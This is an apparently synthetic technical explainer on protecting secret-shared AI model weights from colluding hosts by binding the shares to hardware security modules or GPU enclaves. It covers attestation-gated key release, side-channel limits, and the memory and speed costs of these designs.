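# Binding shares of model weights to hardware security modules or enclaves so that copying leaves evidence

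## Secret-shared model weights and why copying a share leaves no trace

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on. If a company wants other firms to run its model on their machines, an ordinary deployment gives those firms the whole file, which they could then copy.

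Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique from the 1970s, lets the owner of a model's weights split them into pieces and give one piece, a weight share, to each of several hosts, the parties that run the machines. One share alone is useless, but the hosts can run the model together without bringing the shares to one place. They could still combine the shares, and the cryptography provides no way to detect this. One proposed fix is to lock each share inside hardware that resists tampering by the host. A host would then have to break the hardware's protections to copy its share, and somebody might notice.

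### Splitting a single weight

The simplest scheme is additive secret sharing, in which the shares add up to the secret. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that works modulo 256, where counting wraps round from 255 to 0. If the weight is 5, the weight owner draws a random number, say 201, and gives it to host A. Host B gets 5 − 201 = −196, which wraps to 60. Adding the shares recovers the weight, because 201 + 60 = 261, which wraps to 5.

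Host A sees only 201. If host B holds 60, the weight is 5. If host B holds 50, the sum is 251, which is how the scheme stores −5. Every possible weight fits host A's number equally well, so host A learns nothing about the weight, however much computing power it has.

Real weights are fractions, so the owner first converts them to whole numbers. Pentyala and colleagues multiply each weight by 2^16 and round, so 1.5 becomes 98,304, and they wrap at 2^64 instead of 256. The owner then splits every weight, so a host holds at least one random-looking number for each weight in the model.

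### Computing without combining

Suppose the model uses the same shares to compute 3 × weight + 2, where 3 is the input. Host A computes 3 × 201 + 2 = 605, which wraps to 93. Host B computes 3 × 60 = 180. The two results add up to 273, which wraps to 17, the right answer for a weight of 5. The hosts exchanged no messages during the computation.

This works because both hosts know the input. If the input is secret too, each host holds only a share of it, and the product contains cross terms that neither host can compute alone. The standard fix is a Beaver triple: a trusted dealer prepares random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, and hands them out as shares. Say the weight is 5, the secret input is 3, and the dealer chose *a* = 7, *b* = 4 and *c* = 28. The hosts reveal two masked differences, *d* = 5 − 7 = −2 and *e* = 3 − 4 = −1, which give nothing away because *a* and *b* are random.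 They then compute

*c* + *d·b* + *e·a* + *d·e* = 28 − 8 − 7 + 2 = 15

on their shares, and end up with shares of 15. Each multiplication of this kind costs a round of messages. Deciding whether a shared number is negative, which neural networks do constantly, also requires the hosts to communicate, since the sign depends on both shares.

Published systems mostly use these methods to hide the user's input. *FuseFSS* (2026), a system for language models, treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. The weights can also be hidden. In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) built a system in which organisations split their models into additive shares and a group of servers computes on them. This made inference much slower. A small image model that took about half a millisecond without secret sharing took 466 milliseconds with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five, all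 on one laptop with no network delay. If hosts pooled their shares, the model would run at ordinary speed, so they have a practical reason to pool even if they don't want to sell the model.

### The threshold and the non-collusion assumption

With additive sharing, every host has to contribute its share to rebuild the weights. In other schemes, any *t* of the *n* hosts can rebuild them, where *t* is called the threshold. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these, Shamir's scheme, as a building block. In Shamir's scheme, the owner makes the secret the starting height of a random curve and gives each host one point on the curve. For a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line. If the secret is 5 and the random slope is 3, three hosts get points at heights 8, 11 and 14. Any two hosts can trace the line back to 5, but a single host's point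 is consistent with every possible secret. Real systems use wrapped numbers here too. A lower threshold keeps the service running when a host drops out, but fewer hosts then need to collude to rebuild the weights.

Pooling here means hosts combining copied shares to recover the weights without permission. The non-collusion assumption is that fewer hosts than the threshold will pool their shares. *Silent Guardians* (2026) treats this assumption as inherent to two-server protocols of this kind, because two shares are always enough to rebuild the secret.

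*P²RAG* (2026), a design for private document search, repeats the reasons Microsoft researchers gave in 2011 for assuming that the parties won't collude: collusion may be too costly, illegal or against their business interests, and attackers who break into two systems separately may have no chance to coordinate. These are decent reasons to expect no collusion, but none of them gives the weight owner a way to check.

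A weight owner can avoid this problem by running one of the computing servers itself, as each model's owner does in the system that Seo and colleagues built. Rebuilding a model from additive shares requires every share, so the other servers cannot do it without the owner's help. An owner willing to do this has little need for special hardware, but it must supply a machine for every computation, which is much of what it hoped to hand over to the hosts.

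### Why pooling is silent

Suppose two hosts collude. Each copies its share from the disk of a machine it administers, and one sends its copy to the other over a private link or on a physical drive. Reading a file doesn't change its contents, and each host controls any access log its operating system keeps. The hosts add the two copies together, number by number, to recover the weights. They then run the model offline on separate machines, outside the protocol, while the original shares keep serving requests.

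The weight owner sees only the messages that the protocol sends it. Those depend on the shares, the inputs and the random numbers, and copying alters none of them. If *V* stands for everything the owner receives, then

P(*V* | pooling) = P(*V* | no pooling),

and no statistical test on *V* can do better than a guess. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol faithfully while trying to learn what it should not. Hosts that pool can follow the protocol to the letter.

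Dziembowski and colleagues write that the dealer (here, the weight owner) cannot detect collusion unless she can listen in on an unprotected channel between the colluders. In *More is Merrier*, Gong, Henry and colleagues (2022) call the non-collusion assumption "highly susceptible to covert, undetectable collusion". Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) write that this kind of leakage "is often impossible to detect".

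Dziembowski and colleagues reject the idea of having the owner digitally sign each share to identify a host that leaks it, because the host can strip off the signature and send the bare numbers. Colluding hosts can also avoid showing each other their shares by running a joint computation that outputs only what they want to know. For model weights, this could be as simple as running the ordinary protocol on queries the owner never approved.

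### Making colluders betray each other

Secret sharing with snitching forces colluders to compute many hashes (short fingerprints of data) to reconstruct the secret. One machine can do this quickly, but machines that don't trust each other would be impractically slow at doing it jointly, so at least one colluder ends up with a record that proves the reconstruction. That colluder can take the proof to a judge, such as a program on a blockchain, which confiscates another colluder's deposit.

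Bormet and colleagues extended the scheme to colluders who can rely on a trusted third party, and removed the need for honest hosts to compute hashes jointly. The scheme is still poorly suited to model weights. It is designed for secrets that become public later, such as sealed bids, and the deposits stay locked until then. Weights have no such date, so the deposits would have to stay locked for as long as the model was worth stealing. The scheme also doesn't help if one party controls *t* of the shares, because that party needs no accomplices who might betray it.

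Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, object that colluders may use channels that the designers never foresaw, such as cloud computing on encrypted data. They drop all assumptions about how the hosts collude. Their simplest mechanism rewards the first party to prove that it knows something about the secret and fines all the others. But that report alone doesn't identify who took part, so the mechanism may fine innocent hosts too.

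Both approaches work only if a colluder comes forward. Hardware binding instead relies on evidence in the machine, which might survive even if everyone involved keeps quiet.

### Four terms from hardware security

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally, so the keys never have to leave it. The US standards agency NIST includes "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant" protection in its glossary definition, *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*. Tamper-evident means that opening the casing leaves visible signs.

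An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor, virtual machine or GPU that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the version on AMD's server chips. It encrypts a virtual machine's entire memory with a key that the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to control its virtual machines, never has. The design is meant to protect against a cloud company that misuses the hypervisor, but it assumes that the same company won't carry out invasive physical attacks on the machine. This assumption is awkward for weight shares because the host that might want to steal a share also has the machine in its building.

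Attestation is a signed report from the hardware identifying the software and firmware it is running. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party decides whether to trust the attester. Here the attester is the host's machine and the relying party is the weight owner. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor measures the virtual machine's starting contents and signs the result with a key derived from fuses set in the factory. The report does not show that the software is free of bugs or back doors.

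A side channel leaks information through something other than the intended output. NIST's *side channel* entry mentions execution time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emanations. Attackers usually use side channels to steal cryptographic keys. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD doesn't promise that its design stops side channels, although it has closed some of them.

### The proposal as a claim

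The proposal makes two testable claims. The first is that a host that never holds its share in readable form cannot copy the share without an extraction event, which means getting the share, or the key that protects it, out of the hardware against the hardware's rules. The second is that an extraction event leaves a trace, which is a lasting physical or digital change from which someone other than the host could infer what happened.

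Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Confidential Federated Computations* about a Google system that processes data from users' devices inside enclaves. They write that any compromise of the enclave code will either be publicly detectable or require both a hardware failure and an operator who exploits it. The second case is the worrying one here, because a host that wants the weights is such an operator. They also exclude physical attacks and suggest multiparty computation as a future defence against enclave failure. Hardware binding uses the same two tools in the opposite order, with the enclave as the defence if the parties holding shares collude.

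When shares are bound to secure hardware, anyone pooling them must extract *t* shares, and each extraction is a chance of leaving a trace. This advantage shrinks if every host uses the same product and one flaw compromises them all, which is a reason to mix suppliers. According to *P²RAG*, the messaging service Signal does this for its key recovery, using enclaves from different hardware platforms.

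The claim holds only if the share is confined to the hardware. If a backup contains a readable copy, or a key passes through the host's ordinary memory during provisioning, the host could still copy the share without leaving evidence. The hardware must also control what the share is used for, or the hosts could run the model for themselves without removing the share from the hardware.

Copying also leaves evidence only if extracting the share changes something. Drilling through a casing does, but an attacker who only observes the device may change nothing. TechTarget's *side channel attack*, a trade-press reference entry, says that such attacks often leave no trace and might not alter the system while it runs. This is a general remark, not a measurement, but it goes against the idea that every theft must break something. Researchers have also shown practical attacks on the memory of current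 enclaves, and whether those leave evidence depends on the attack.

Finally, someone other than the host must see the change. The host owns the building, employs the technicians and keeps the maintenance records. The weight owner won't learn of a broken seal inside a locked rack until an outsider inspects it, and a host that expects a visit may have time to replace the machine.

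## How a share is bound to hardware, from provisioning to use

Hardware binding fails if anyone can keep a readable copy of a share, so the easiest way to find its weak points is to follow one share from the weight owner to the host. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, covers running a whole model on machines its owner doesn't trust. The steps are much the same for a share, except that each host has its own enclave and key.

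### Wrapping the share

The owner starts with the full weights on its own machines, where its staff could copy them. It splits the weights into shares and wraps each share, which means encrypting it under a random key, typically 32 bytes long regardless of the share's size. The owner can then send the wrapped share over an ordinary network, and the host can keep it on an ordinary disk, because the file is useless without the key. A host could still store the file for years in the hope that someone breaks the encryption or steals the key, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as a risk.

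Each share needs a different key. If all the shares used the same key, a host would only have to extract it from its own enclave to be able to unwrap every other host's file.

The owner's originals are still readable after provisioning. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying them, since a leftover copy is an easier target for a thief. Keeping a copy also weakens later evidence against the hosts, who can argue that the owner leaked the weights. A stricter alternative is to train the model and prepare it for release inside an enclave, so that even the owner's staff never hold readable weights.

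### Releasing the key

The host starts an enclave running a program that the owner has approved. The program is a generic loader that fetches a wrapped share, unwraps it and computes with it. It contains no secrets, so it doesn't matter that the host can read it. Key release then takes four steps:

1. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. The hardware signs an attestation report containing a fingerprint of the program and the temporary public key.
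3. A key manager, the service that holds the wrapping key, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
4. The key manager encrypts the wrapping key under the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

The public key has to be inside the signed report. Otherwise the host could show a genuine report and supply its own public key.

Anyone who controls the key manager can unwrap the share, so it matters where the key manager runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options. A cloud company's built-in key manager is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the owner's cloud account can grant themselves access with a simple policy edit. If the cloud company is also the host, it has physical access to the key manager, which defeats the purpose. The owner can instead run a key manager on its own machine, but building the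 service securely and checking attestation reports correctly are both hard. Finally, the key manager can run inside the enclave itself, so that the key never leaves protected memory, but some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart.

In its report on securing model weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) asks for the strictest arrangement, in which the enclave generates the key and is the only place that stores it. For split weights, a key manager on the owner's machine seems good enough if the owner is keeping the original weights anyway, but an owner that has destroyed them has more reason to follow RAND.

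The fingerprint covers only what the machine loads at startup. Confidential AI, which sells enclave-based hosting, explains in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* that two different programs started later on the same machine produce the same attestation. A key manager that relied on the attestation alone would release the key to either. A host could start a second program next to the approved one, use it to request the key and write the share to disk. Confidential AI had to add a separate way of identifying each program.

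The owner also needs to know what the approved program does. If the host compiles it, the host could add a function that outputs the share. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party audit the source code and making the build reproducible, so that the owner can compile the same source and compare the results. The key manager should refuse any enclave in debug mode, which lets the operator watch what the enclave does. It should also refuse old versions with known flaws, because the host could start one, obtain the key in the normal way and then exploit the flaw.

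### Loading, using and erasing the share

The enclave reads the wrapped file from the host's disk and unwraps it in protected memory. The host sees an encrypted file go in and the protocol's messages come out.

Those messages can reveal the share even if the hardware works perfectly. In the earlier example, host A held the share 201 and computed 3 × 201 + 2, which wraps to 93. If the 201 is now in an enclave, which returns 93 to a host that knows the input was 3, the host can solve 3 × share + 2 = 93, with the same wrapping, and recover 201. Real layers multiply by large tables of weights, but the same method works on them. If a table has 4,000 columns, 4,000 well-chosen inputs reveal the host's whole share of it. RAND similarly warns about code that reads out a single weight, since anyone can run it repeatedly until they have them all.

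Enclaves can hide their individual answers by adding random numbers that cancel out. If enclave A adds 50 and enclave B subtracts 50, the hosts see 143 and 130, which still add up to the correct answer, 17, modulo 256. But anyone who knows that the input was 3 and the answer was 17 can work out the weight. So the enclaves also have to keep the result of each layer split between them, as the Beaver-triple method does, and reveal only the model's final output.

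Erasure is simpler because the processor encrypts an enclave's memory with a temporary key, and once that key is gone, whatever remains in the memory chips is unreadable. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, used patents, driver code and experiments to work out how NVIDIA's GPUs handle erasure. The GPU can reset itself, deleting its communication keys and wiping its memory before that memory becomes visible to the rest of the machine. The wrapped file stays on the host's disk, so the owner should also tell the key manager to refuse further requests for the file's key. These steps don't remove any readable copy the host made earlier.

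### Three ways to bind a share

In this sequence, the share stays inside an enclave while the model runs. That is one of three possible designs, and RAND's report has a rough counterpart for each. RAND defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the top operations of the most capable states.

**The share stays inside an HSM.** The device stores the share and does all the computing with it, so the host never has a readable copy. RAND recommends a design like this at its highest security level, where HSM-like devices built for machine learning would hold the weights as well as the keys. These devices would run and fine-tune the model, but the hardware would prevent them from outputting the weights. RAND considers this "far more robust" than its other proposals, partly because certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already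 protect their most valuable keys in a similar way.

Ordinary HSMs handle small keys and lack the memory and speed for this job. In 2024 RAND knew of no device that could do it. RAND also left open how such devices would copy weights to one another when demand rises, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from a device's outputs. A device for weight shares would also have to exchange messages with the devices on other hosts at every layer.

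**An HSM protects the wrapping key, but the server holds the unwrapped share.** This design is much easier to build, and it resembles RAND's second level, which requires encrypted storage and a key management system. When the server starts, the HSM unwraps the share or supplies a key that does, and the readable share goes into the server's ordinary memory.

The host administers that server, so it can copy the share from memory. It can also copy the share from the GPU, because the machine's administrators can freely read GPU memory in the normal mode of NVIDIA's GPUs, as Gu and colleagues note. There is no extraction event in either case, because the HSM's rules allow the unwrapping. Nobody has opened the casing or exploited a flaw, and the HSM has handled one ordinary request as it would for an honest host, so a better casing or a more detailed log wouldn't help.

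This design therefore binds the share only while it is at rest. This helps if someone steals a disk or a backup, but it does nothing about hosts pooling their shares, because those hosts run the servers.

**The share is readable only inside a joint CPU and GPU enclave.** The host runs the machine but cannot read the memory that holds the share, so it must defeat the hardware or its software to copy the share. RAND recommends enclaves at its fourth security level, on three conditions: the enclave must resist physical attack, the key must exist only inside it, and it must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU enclaves did not meet the first condition. It also called the technology "nascent", although the experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

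GPU enclaves have since become ordinary products. Red Hat (2026) lists NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as supporting them, with the next generation, Rubin, to follow. This is the only one of the three designs that an owner could buy today and that protects the share during use.

### How the enclave extends to the GPU

A CPU enclave protects data only within the processor and the virtual machine's encrypted memory. Disks and network cards cannot read the encrypted memory, so the virtual machine encrypts outgoing data itself and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the devices can access.

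A GPU needs more than this because it computes on the data and has to have it in readable form. NVIDIA's answer is to give the GPU a protected region of its own and an encrypted link to the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues traced how this works on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's system processor, which manages the chip, agree on a master secret. From this they derive 44 separate keys for different kinds of traffic. A weight share then takes this route:

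1. The virtual machine unwraps the share in its own encrypted memory.
2. It encrypts the share again with one of the keys it has in common with the GPU, and puts the result in the staging buffer.
3. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into its protected region.

The host can read the staging buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers in normal mode, about 8% of reads returned a value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 locations), and NVIDIA has not published what those locations are for.

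The same researchers found that the traffic leaks some information, such as which commands the driver sends and the rough size of some transfers. They couldn't assess the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, because its code is closed. This gap matters because AI software normally uses CUDA to load weights onto a GPU.

According to *CloakLM* (2026), the hardware controls who may read the GPU's memory but leaves its contents, including the share, unencrypted because decrypting them at every access would be too slow. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who cut the package open. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

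The GPU can attest to its own firmware and settings. It signs a report of up to 64 measurements of them, using a key it derives from a unique secret burned into the chip at the factory. A verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.

This shows that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware, but not who is at the other end of the encrypted link. The driver in the virtual machine holds the link's keys, and the virtual machine handles the readable share before the GPU gets it. In the setup that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier runs in that virtual machine too. If the host could install its own driver there, it could copy the share while the GPU still passed every test. Intel likewise states in its documentation that a GPU alone is not a complete enclave, and that the CPU enclave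 has to supply the measurements that establish trust in it.

The weight owner should therefore check both reports before releasing the key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that does this with signed reports from an Intel processor and the GPU, and also encrypts the links between GPUs. In *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, Kostal (2026) proposes a standard format that combines the results into one token. The token contains a temporary key for delivering a secret and a claim that the secret will stay within the verified CPU and GPUs.

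Some GPUs and other AI chips have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe connecting such a chip directly to a CPU enclave but warn that this is "not airtight" because the data crosses to the chip unencrypted. *Amulet* (2025) avoids the problem by having the CPU enclave scramble the weights before sending them to an untrusted GPU. The host could copy the scrambled weights, but they should be of little use without information that stays in the enclave. *Amulet* is a system for whole models on users' own devices, so the scrambling would need to be adapted to work on secret shares.

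### Two secrets instead of one

Researchers at a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, discussed using enclaves to stop collusion among the hosts of a blockchain. Their design, included in the seminar report (Kate, Loss and Nayak, 2025, in *Next-Generation Secure Distributed Computing*), starts from the requirement that adding enclaves must not make a secret-sharing system less private. No enclave can therefore store the whole secret, because breaking that one enclave would reveal it.

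Haller, Leinweber and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography*, measured how this requirement affects signing speed by comparing enclaves that each hold a complete signing key with enclaves that each hold one share of it. Signing was 21 to 28 times faster than the standard method without enclaves when each enclave held the complete key, but only 2 to 4 times faster when each held a share. However, if each enclave holds the complete key, breaking one enclave leaks it.

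In the Dagstuhl design, the hosts share a secret *s* in the ordinary way, and their enclaves share a second, independent secret *s′*. The protected secret is the sum, *s* + *s′*. Each host can therefore read its share of *s*, but only its enclave can read the share of *s′*.

Take the weight 5 again, with two hosts and numbers that wrap at 256. The owner draws *s′* = 77 at random, which makes *s* = 5 − 77 = −72, or 184 after wrapping. It then splits both numbers:

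| | Host A | Host B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece the host can read | 30 | 154 | 184 |
| Piece inside the enclave | 200 | 133 | 77 |

If the hosts pool the pieces they can read, they get 184, but the weight could still be anything because they don't know *s′*. To find the weight, they also have to break into the enclaves.

If every enclave is broken and the attacker learns that *s′* is 77, the attacker still needs *s*, which the hosts hold in ordinary shares. A single host's share reveals nothing about *s*. The system is then as secure as plain secret sharing, which assumes that the hosts don't collude.

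The second secret helps mainly against outsiders. If the enclaves held the only shares, a remote attacker with a flaw that worked on all of them, or a chip maker with a back door, could rebuild the weights without help from any host. With two secrets, the attacker also needs the hosts' own pieces. But a host that breaks its own enclave already has its other piece, so against colluding hosts the design is about as strong as locking each share in an enclave. The second secret also adds no evidence of copying, because a host can still copy its readable piece without leaving a trace, so any evidence has to come from the enclaves.

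**Why a crash stops the service.** Kate and colleagues point out that this protection has an unavoidable drawback, which is that the service has to stop if the enclaves fail. If the system could keep running without the enclaves' secret, colluding hosts could crash their enclaves on purpose and use the same fallback.

The threshold determines how many enclave failures stop the service. If any two of three enclaves can run it, the service survives one crash but not two. With additive sharing, as in the table, a single crash stops it.

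### Applying the design to model weights

The Dagstuhl group had in mind a blockchain's random number generator, whose secret is a short key. Protecting model weights instead would change the design in several ways.

Setup would be easier in one respect, because a weight owner can split the weights itself. The blockchain has no trusted party to hand out shares, so its hosts and enclaves have to run a protocol to create them. A weight owner that keeps the original weights can also issue new shares after an enclave fails permanently, although the service would stay down until it did. But each host would store two numbers for every weight instead of one, and the enclave would need room for its share.

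The larger difference is in what the enclave can safely output. In most of the threshold schemes that Haller and colleagues describe, a host uses its share as an exponent, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the share. A neural network layer uses weights in ordinary multiplication, which is easy to undo, as the example with 93 showed. So every layer's inputs and results would have to stay split among the hosts and their enclaves. With two hosts, that would be a four-way computation, which needs many more messages than the blockchain does.

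The enclaves would also need a different rule for when to compute. In the Dagstuhl design, each enclave follows the blockchain and contributes only when the next random number is due. Requests to an AI model arrive at any time, and enclaves that answered all of them would let the hosts run the model for themselves. The enclaves could accept only requests that the weight owner has signed, but then the owner would have to approve queries one by one or in batches.

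Updating the enclave program changes its fingerprint. Kate and colleagues suggest that the old program could encrypt its piece for the new one once the new fingerprint appears on the blockchain. Whoever approves updates could therefore approve a program that outputs the piece. In the blockchain design, the hosts might do this, but the fingerprint would be public, so anyone could compile the published source code and see that its fingerprint didn't match. For model weights, the owner could approve each update itself and publish the fingerprints in a log that the hosts cannot edit.

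## Whether multi-gigabyte shares fit inside protected hardware

Size is not a problem if an HSM only has to hold the 32-byte wrapping key. Designs that keep the share itself inside an HSM or enclave need enough protected memory for the whole share and must read it fast enough to run the model.

### How large a share is

The AI model Kimi K2.5 has a trillion weights, according to NVIDIA. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, it would take up 1 TB. If the owner splits it using arithmetic that wraps at 256, each host gets one random-looking byte per weight, so each share is also 1 TB. Adding hosts doesn't make the shares smaller, so ten hosts would store 10 TB in total.

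Shares of this kind work for storage, but their numbers are too small for computation. A neural network layer adds up thousands of products, and the total would wrap around many times. Pentyala and colleagues use 64-bit numbers to leave room for these sums. At 8 bytes per weight, each host's share of the trillion-weight model is 8 TB. Some systems use 32-bit numbers, which would cut each share to 4 TB but leave less room for the sums.

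A host can't turn a 1 TB share into an 8 TB one by padding each number with zeros. In the earlier example, the shares 201 and 60 add to 261, which wraps to 5 in 8-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, 261 doesn't wrap, so the hosts would compute with the wrong weight. To correct this, they would have to work out together which of the trillion sums wrapped, without revealing any of them. It is simpler for the owner to send 8 TB shares from the start.

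Multiplying the weights by a secret input takes still more memory. In the Beaver-triple method, each host uses the masked weights *d* and its share of the random mask *a*. The weights don't change between requests, so the hosts can compute *d* once and keep it. But *d* and the share of *a* take up 8 TB each, or 16 TB per host. The masked weights aren't secret, but the GPU still has to read them at full speed.

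### Random material for every request

The hosts also use up random material each time they run the model. To find out whether a hidden number is negative, both *FuseFSS* and the system that Pentyala and colleagues built use keys that a dealer prepares in advance, and each key works for only one comparison.

In *FuseFSS*, a run of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) used 69 GB of one-time material, and a run on 64 tokens used 134 GB. A 64-bit share of that model would be 56 GB. The runs treated the weights as public, so hiding them would also require the material for the Beaver triples.

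Hiding the weights also makes more of the computation secret, because every intermediate result depends on them. Pentyala and colleagues measured this on a model that predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The model has about 800,000 weights, so a share at 64 bits per weight is 6.4 MB. Each server sent 0.5 MB per prediction when only the drug was secret, but 41.5 MB, more than six times the size of the share, when the protein and the weights were secret too. The number of comparisons rose from about 12,600 to 435,000. Each comparison uses a key larger than a kilobyte, so one prediction would use at least 435 MB of keys.

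### What an HSM can hold

Thales' July 2026 product brief *Luna Network HSM 7* lists up to 64 MB of memory for the top models of a rack-mounted HSM. It would take about 15,600 of these devices to hold a 1 TB share and 125,000 to hold an 8 TB share.

The drug-binding model's share would fit in one of them, but the comparison keys for a single prediction would not. Customers can run their own code inside the Luna, so in principle it could compute with a small share.

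Speed is also a problem. Thales quotes 17,000 encryption operations per second but doesn't state how much data each one covers. At 1 KB per operation, the device would take about 16 hours to decrypt 1 TB. Even with faster encryption, its two fastest network ports carry a combined 2.5 GB per second, so sending 8 TB through the device would take at least 53 minutes. A model normally reads a large part of its weights to generate each token, and NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU reads 19.2 TB per second from its own memory.

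Cloud companies limit the number of keys rather than the number of bytes. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, allows at most 16,666 keys in a group of its newer HSMs. Microsoft allows 3,200 in its Azure Cloud HSM, regardless of key size. At 32 bytes per key, those limits come to about 533 KB and 102 KB. AWS gives its HSMs' speed in digital signatures per second, which reflects what customers use them for. A pair of HSMs can produce about 2,000 per second using a common type of signature.

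HSM manufacturers don't intend the devices for bulk data. Microsoft recommends that customers encrypting large amounts of data keep only a top-level key in the HSM and use it to wrap the other keys. IBM lets customers store wrapped keys on unprotected disks, but any data that its HSM encrypts or decrypts must enter the device. IBM recommends using the main processor on its mainframes for bulk encryption and the HSM card for protecting keys.

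An HSM that held a whole share would therefore have to be more like a GPU in a tamper-resistant casing, similar to the devices RAND proposed, than any product in these catalogues.

### What GPU enclaves can hold

GPU enclaves have far more memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports 183 GB of usable memory on each B200 GPU, whether or not confidential mode was on. The mode reserves only 0.7 GB. A 1 TB share needs six of these GPUs, which fit in one eight-GPU machine, and an 8 TB share needs 44, which take up six machines.

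| Memory needed per host | Luna HSMs (64 MB) | B200 GPUs (183 GB) | Rubin GPUs (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (8-bit share) | 15,625 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 TB (32-bit share) | 62,500 | 22 | 14 |
| 8 TB (64-bit share) | 125,000 | 44 | 28 |
| 16 TB (64-bit, with masked weights) | 250,000 | 88 | 56 |

These counts leave little or no room for one-time material, and the Rubin column is based on total memory, some of which the system will need.

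Spreading a share over six machines also means that data sent between their GPUs has to pass through the CPU on both the sending and receiving machines. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. The Blackwell benchmark covers only a single machine, so it doesn't measure the effect.

A larger machine would avoid the problem. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack now in full production, connects 72 GPUs with a total of 20.7 TB of memory. An 8 TB share would take up 28 of the GPUs and leave 12.7 TB free. It is hard to say whether that is enough for the one-time material. If the material grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would use about 19 TB for 64 tokens. The material probably grows more slowly, since it depends mainly on the number of intermediate results. The hosts could also load it in parts.

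Memory is therefore not a fundamental obstacle, but each host would need roughly a rack of current equipment to hold a share of a model that fits on six GPUs unsplit.

### What the enclave adds to the cost

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured how much an enclave slows a model down. Each model ran twice on the same machine, with the same GPUs and disks, and only the confidential settings of the GPU and the virtual machine changed. MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, produced about 1.5% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode on four GPUs and about 3% fewer on eight.

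The researchers work for Confidential AI, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but a university group found similar performance losses on older hardware. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 and less than 10% in CPU enclaves on a single processor. Their largest model, with 70 billion weights, didn't fit in one processor's memory, and when split across two it took longer than their target of 200 milliseconds per token.

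The low figures depend on the software. With a standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, confidential mode cut the speed of a small model on one GPU by 34–39%. Normally, the GPU sends each new token back to the CPU while it starts work on the next one. In confidential mode, the standard software waited for the encrypted copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the copying to a separate thread and making other changes reduced the loss on a single GPU to below 1%. The loss is also larger for short answers on eight GPUs, about 14% at 256 tokens, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the prompt.

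Computing on shares is far slower than running the model in an enclave. *FuseFSS* took 10.6 seconds for one run of an 8-billion-weight model on 64 tokens, even with public weights. In the Blackwell benchmark, a 9-billion-weight model in an enclave took about 7 milliseconds to produce one token for each of eight users, before the researchers fixed the software. The two tests used different GPUs and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the times differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

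Part of the reason is that GPUs are poorly suited to 64-bit whole numbers. Pentyala and colleagues split each number into four 16-bit pieces and multiply the pieces as high-precision decimals, which turns one matrix multiplication into ten. NVIDIA rates the Rubin GPU at 33 trillion high-precision operations per second, against 17,500 trillion at the 8-bit precision that ordinary models can use. At those peak rates, and with ten times as many multiplications, the shared version would be about 5,300 times slower. Splitting the numbers into eight 8-bit pieces lets some GPUs use their faster circuits, but turns one multiplication into 36.

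Large models also save work by using only some of their weights for each token. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, uses 6 billion of its 229 billion. Hosts computing on shares lose this saving unless the protocol shows them which weights each token uses, and that would reveal something about the input and the model.

The 1–3% figure may not hold for computing on shares either. The benchmark's models stayed in GPU memory, so little data crossed the encrypted link from the CPU. That link carries about 10 GB per second per GPU, and computing on shares would require sending one-time material over it for every request. Even half of the 134 GB that LLaMA-7B used would take nearly 7 seconds to transfer, compared with 8.9 seconds for the whole run without an enclave. Spreading the material over several GPUs would help, since each has its own link. Generating it inside the GPU would avoid the transfer, but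 the dealer would have to send short seeds, which are easier to steal.

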